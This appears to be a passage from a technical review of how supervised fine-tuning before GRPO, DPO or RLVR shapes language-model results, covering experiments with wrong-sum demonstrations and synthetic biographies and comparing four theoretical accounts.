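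In that part, the demonstrations were three-line sums in the required layout. Half of the datasets had correct sums and half had nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26.

| SFT before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| 8 correct sums | 60.9 |
| 8 wrong sums | 69.3 |
| Full set of clean worked solutions | 60.7 |

Training on eight wrong sums nearly doubled the final accuracy and worked better than training on thousands of correct solutions to the actual problems. Wrong sums probably beat correct ones by chance, because the two gave similar results at most other dataset sizes. The advantage of small sets of sums over full solutions seems more reliable, since it held for nearly every size from 8 to 256.

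The researchers conclude that SFT teaches form and reinforcement learning teaches function, but their comparison changes the amount of training along with the content. With four passes and four examples per step, the model gets eight small updates from the eight sums and nearly 7,000 from the full dataset. The longer run may have narrowed the model's answers regardless of the solutions' content. Training on eight full solutions, or on 7,000 sums, would separate the effect of content from the effect of more training.

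The scoring also rewards format, since an answer counts only if it follows a specific marker on the last line. Given 32 attempts, the model trained without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems, and the models from the other starting points scored less than 10 points higher. The eight sums therefore seem to have made an existing ability reliable. The effect might be smaller in preference learning, where a human judge or a reward model can give some credit to a good answer in an unexpected format.

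### How far SFT has converged

An experiment with invented facts points the other way, towards more SFT. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote synthetic biographies and asked questions that combine two skills, recalling facts learned in training and reading new facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt names a newspaper's new chief editor, and the model must recall who that editor's business partner is and what the partner's job is. They used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B each skill separately. The second stage was again RLVR, using GRPO to reward correct answers to questions that need both skills.

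Four copies of the model, taken from different points in SFT, received the same GRPO training. The copy from step 1,000, with a training loss of 0.44, did poorly after GRPO. The copy from step 2,000, with a loss of 0.16, did far better, although its score before GRPO had risen only moderately. Results after GRPO peaked at about step 3,000 and were no better or worse at step 4,000, where the loss was 0.0004, so the model had nearly memorised its training data.

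The lack of any decline is surprising because overtraining hurt in the mathematics experiments. The model was also much more certain of its answers at step 4,000 than at step 3,000, which is commonly argued to make a model less able to explore. The difference may be due to the data. A model that has to recall invented facts must memorise them, so a very low training loss means that it has learned what it needs. Memorising worked solutions to mathematics problems helps much less with new problems. A rule for when to stop SFT would have to account for the kind of data, so it couldn't rely on training loss alone.

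In another comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained some models on the combined questions from the start. The table shows the percent accuracy on questions that need both skills.

| SFT data | Stage | Familiar chains of relations | New chains | Chains with a relation absent from training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | After SFT | 26.8 | 26.9 | 22.4 |
| Separate skills | After GRPO | 82.0 | 66.7 | 50.5 |
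| Combined questions | After SFT | 71.9 | 60.2 | 26.1 |
| Combined questions | After GRPO | 79.3 | 67.4 | 33.1 |

Anyone choosing between the SFT models by score would have picked the one trained on combined questions. After GRPO, the two were about equal on new chains, but the model trained on separate skills was far ahead on the hardest questions, a lead confirmed by three repeated runs. With Llama-3.2-1B, training on combined questions gave the better final model on familiar and new chains but the worse one on the hardest questions, so the best first stage also depends on the test.

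These results also show that treating an SFT model's pass@k as a ceiling can underestimate its performance after reinforcement learning. After SFT on separate skills and then GRPO, the model still did better than its own SFT version when both had 512 attempts at each question, because reinforcement learning had made common some solutions that the SFT model rarely or never produced.

### What each theory predicts

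The next table compares these findings with the four lines of theory. "Direction" means that the theory predicts the direction of the result but not its size.

| Finding | Coverage and the KL optimum | Implicit reward | Learning dynamics | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO results level off early in SFT | Direction | Direction | Predicts a decline | Nothing |
| More SFT keeps helping DPO find code flaws | Direction | Nothing | Less harm, but no gain | Nothing |
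| Ordinary preference data changes stances little | Direction and rough size | Nothing | Direction | Nothing |
| Pass@k predicts better than the SFT score (RLVR) | Direction | Nothing | Does not apply | Nothing |
| GRPO removes the effect of wrong reasoning (RLVR) | Direction | Predicts harm | Does not apply | Direction |
| Eight sums beat thousands of solutions (RLVR) | Nothing | Nothing | Does not apply | Nothing |
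| Final results jump, then level off, as SFT converges (RLVR) | Direction | Nothing | Does not apply | Nothing |

Coverage explains these results best. If SFT has to make good answers common enough to find, we would expect a jump and then a plateau, with a later plateau for harder tasks. But the theory doesn't predict where the jump will come, and it doesn't explain the figures of 150 steps on UltraChat and more than 1,000 on the biographies.

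The formula for the KL optimum predicts the size of the change in one case, when the reward ignores a model's stance. The optimum then keeps the SFT model's proportions, so the expected change is zero. The observed changes were fairly small but not zero, which suggests that the reward depended slightly on stance. The formula also accounts for the recovery from corrupted reasoning. That study used $\beta=0.01$, so a reward of 1 for a correct answer would multiply its odds by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, and wipe out almost any difference between SFT models. The final accuracies were indeed nearly equal, but at about 60%, whereas the optimum would be close to perfect, at least on the training problems.

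Under the implicit-reward theory of Wang and colleagues, SFT should matter most at the start, but the theory gives no number of steps. It also doesn't easily explain the results with corrupted examples. If SFT helps because it fits a sensible reward, then training on wrong sums should prepare a model poorly. One could reply that SFT on these sums still fits a reward for the right layout, but then the theory could explain almost any outcome.

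Learning dynamics predicts that longer SFT makes squeezing worse, which on its own suggests that scores should fall where DPO uses other models' answers, but in the experiments they plateaued. The theory fits the stance results better. When the chosen and rejected answers take the same side, the two pushes largely cancel, so the stance should change little. The theory makes no direct prediction for the RLVR results, because Ren and Sutherland's analysis doesn't cover RLVR.

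The forgetting theorems predict that the second stage will undo some of what the model learned in SFT, and it did when the SFT data contained corrupted reasoning. Forgetting was desirable here, even though it would count as damage under the theorems' measure, the SFT loss.
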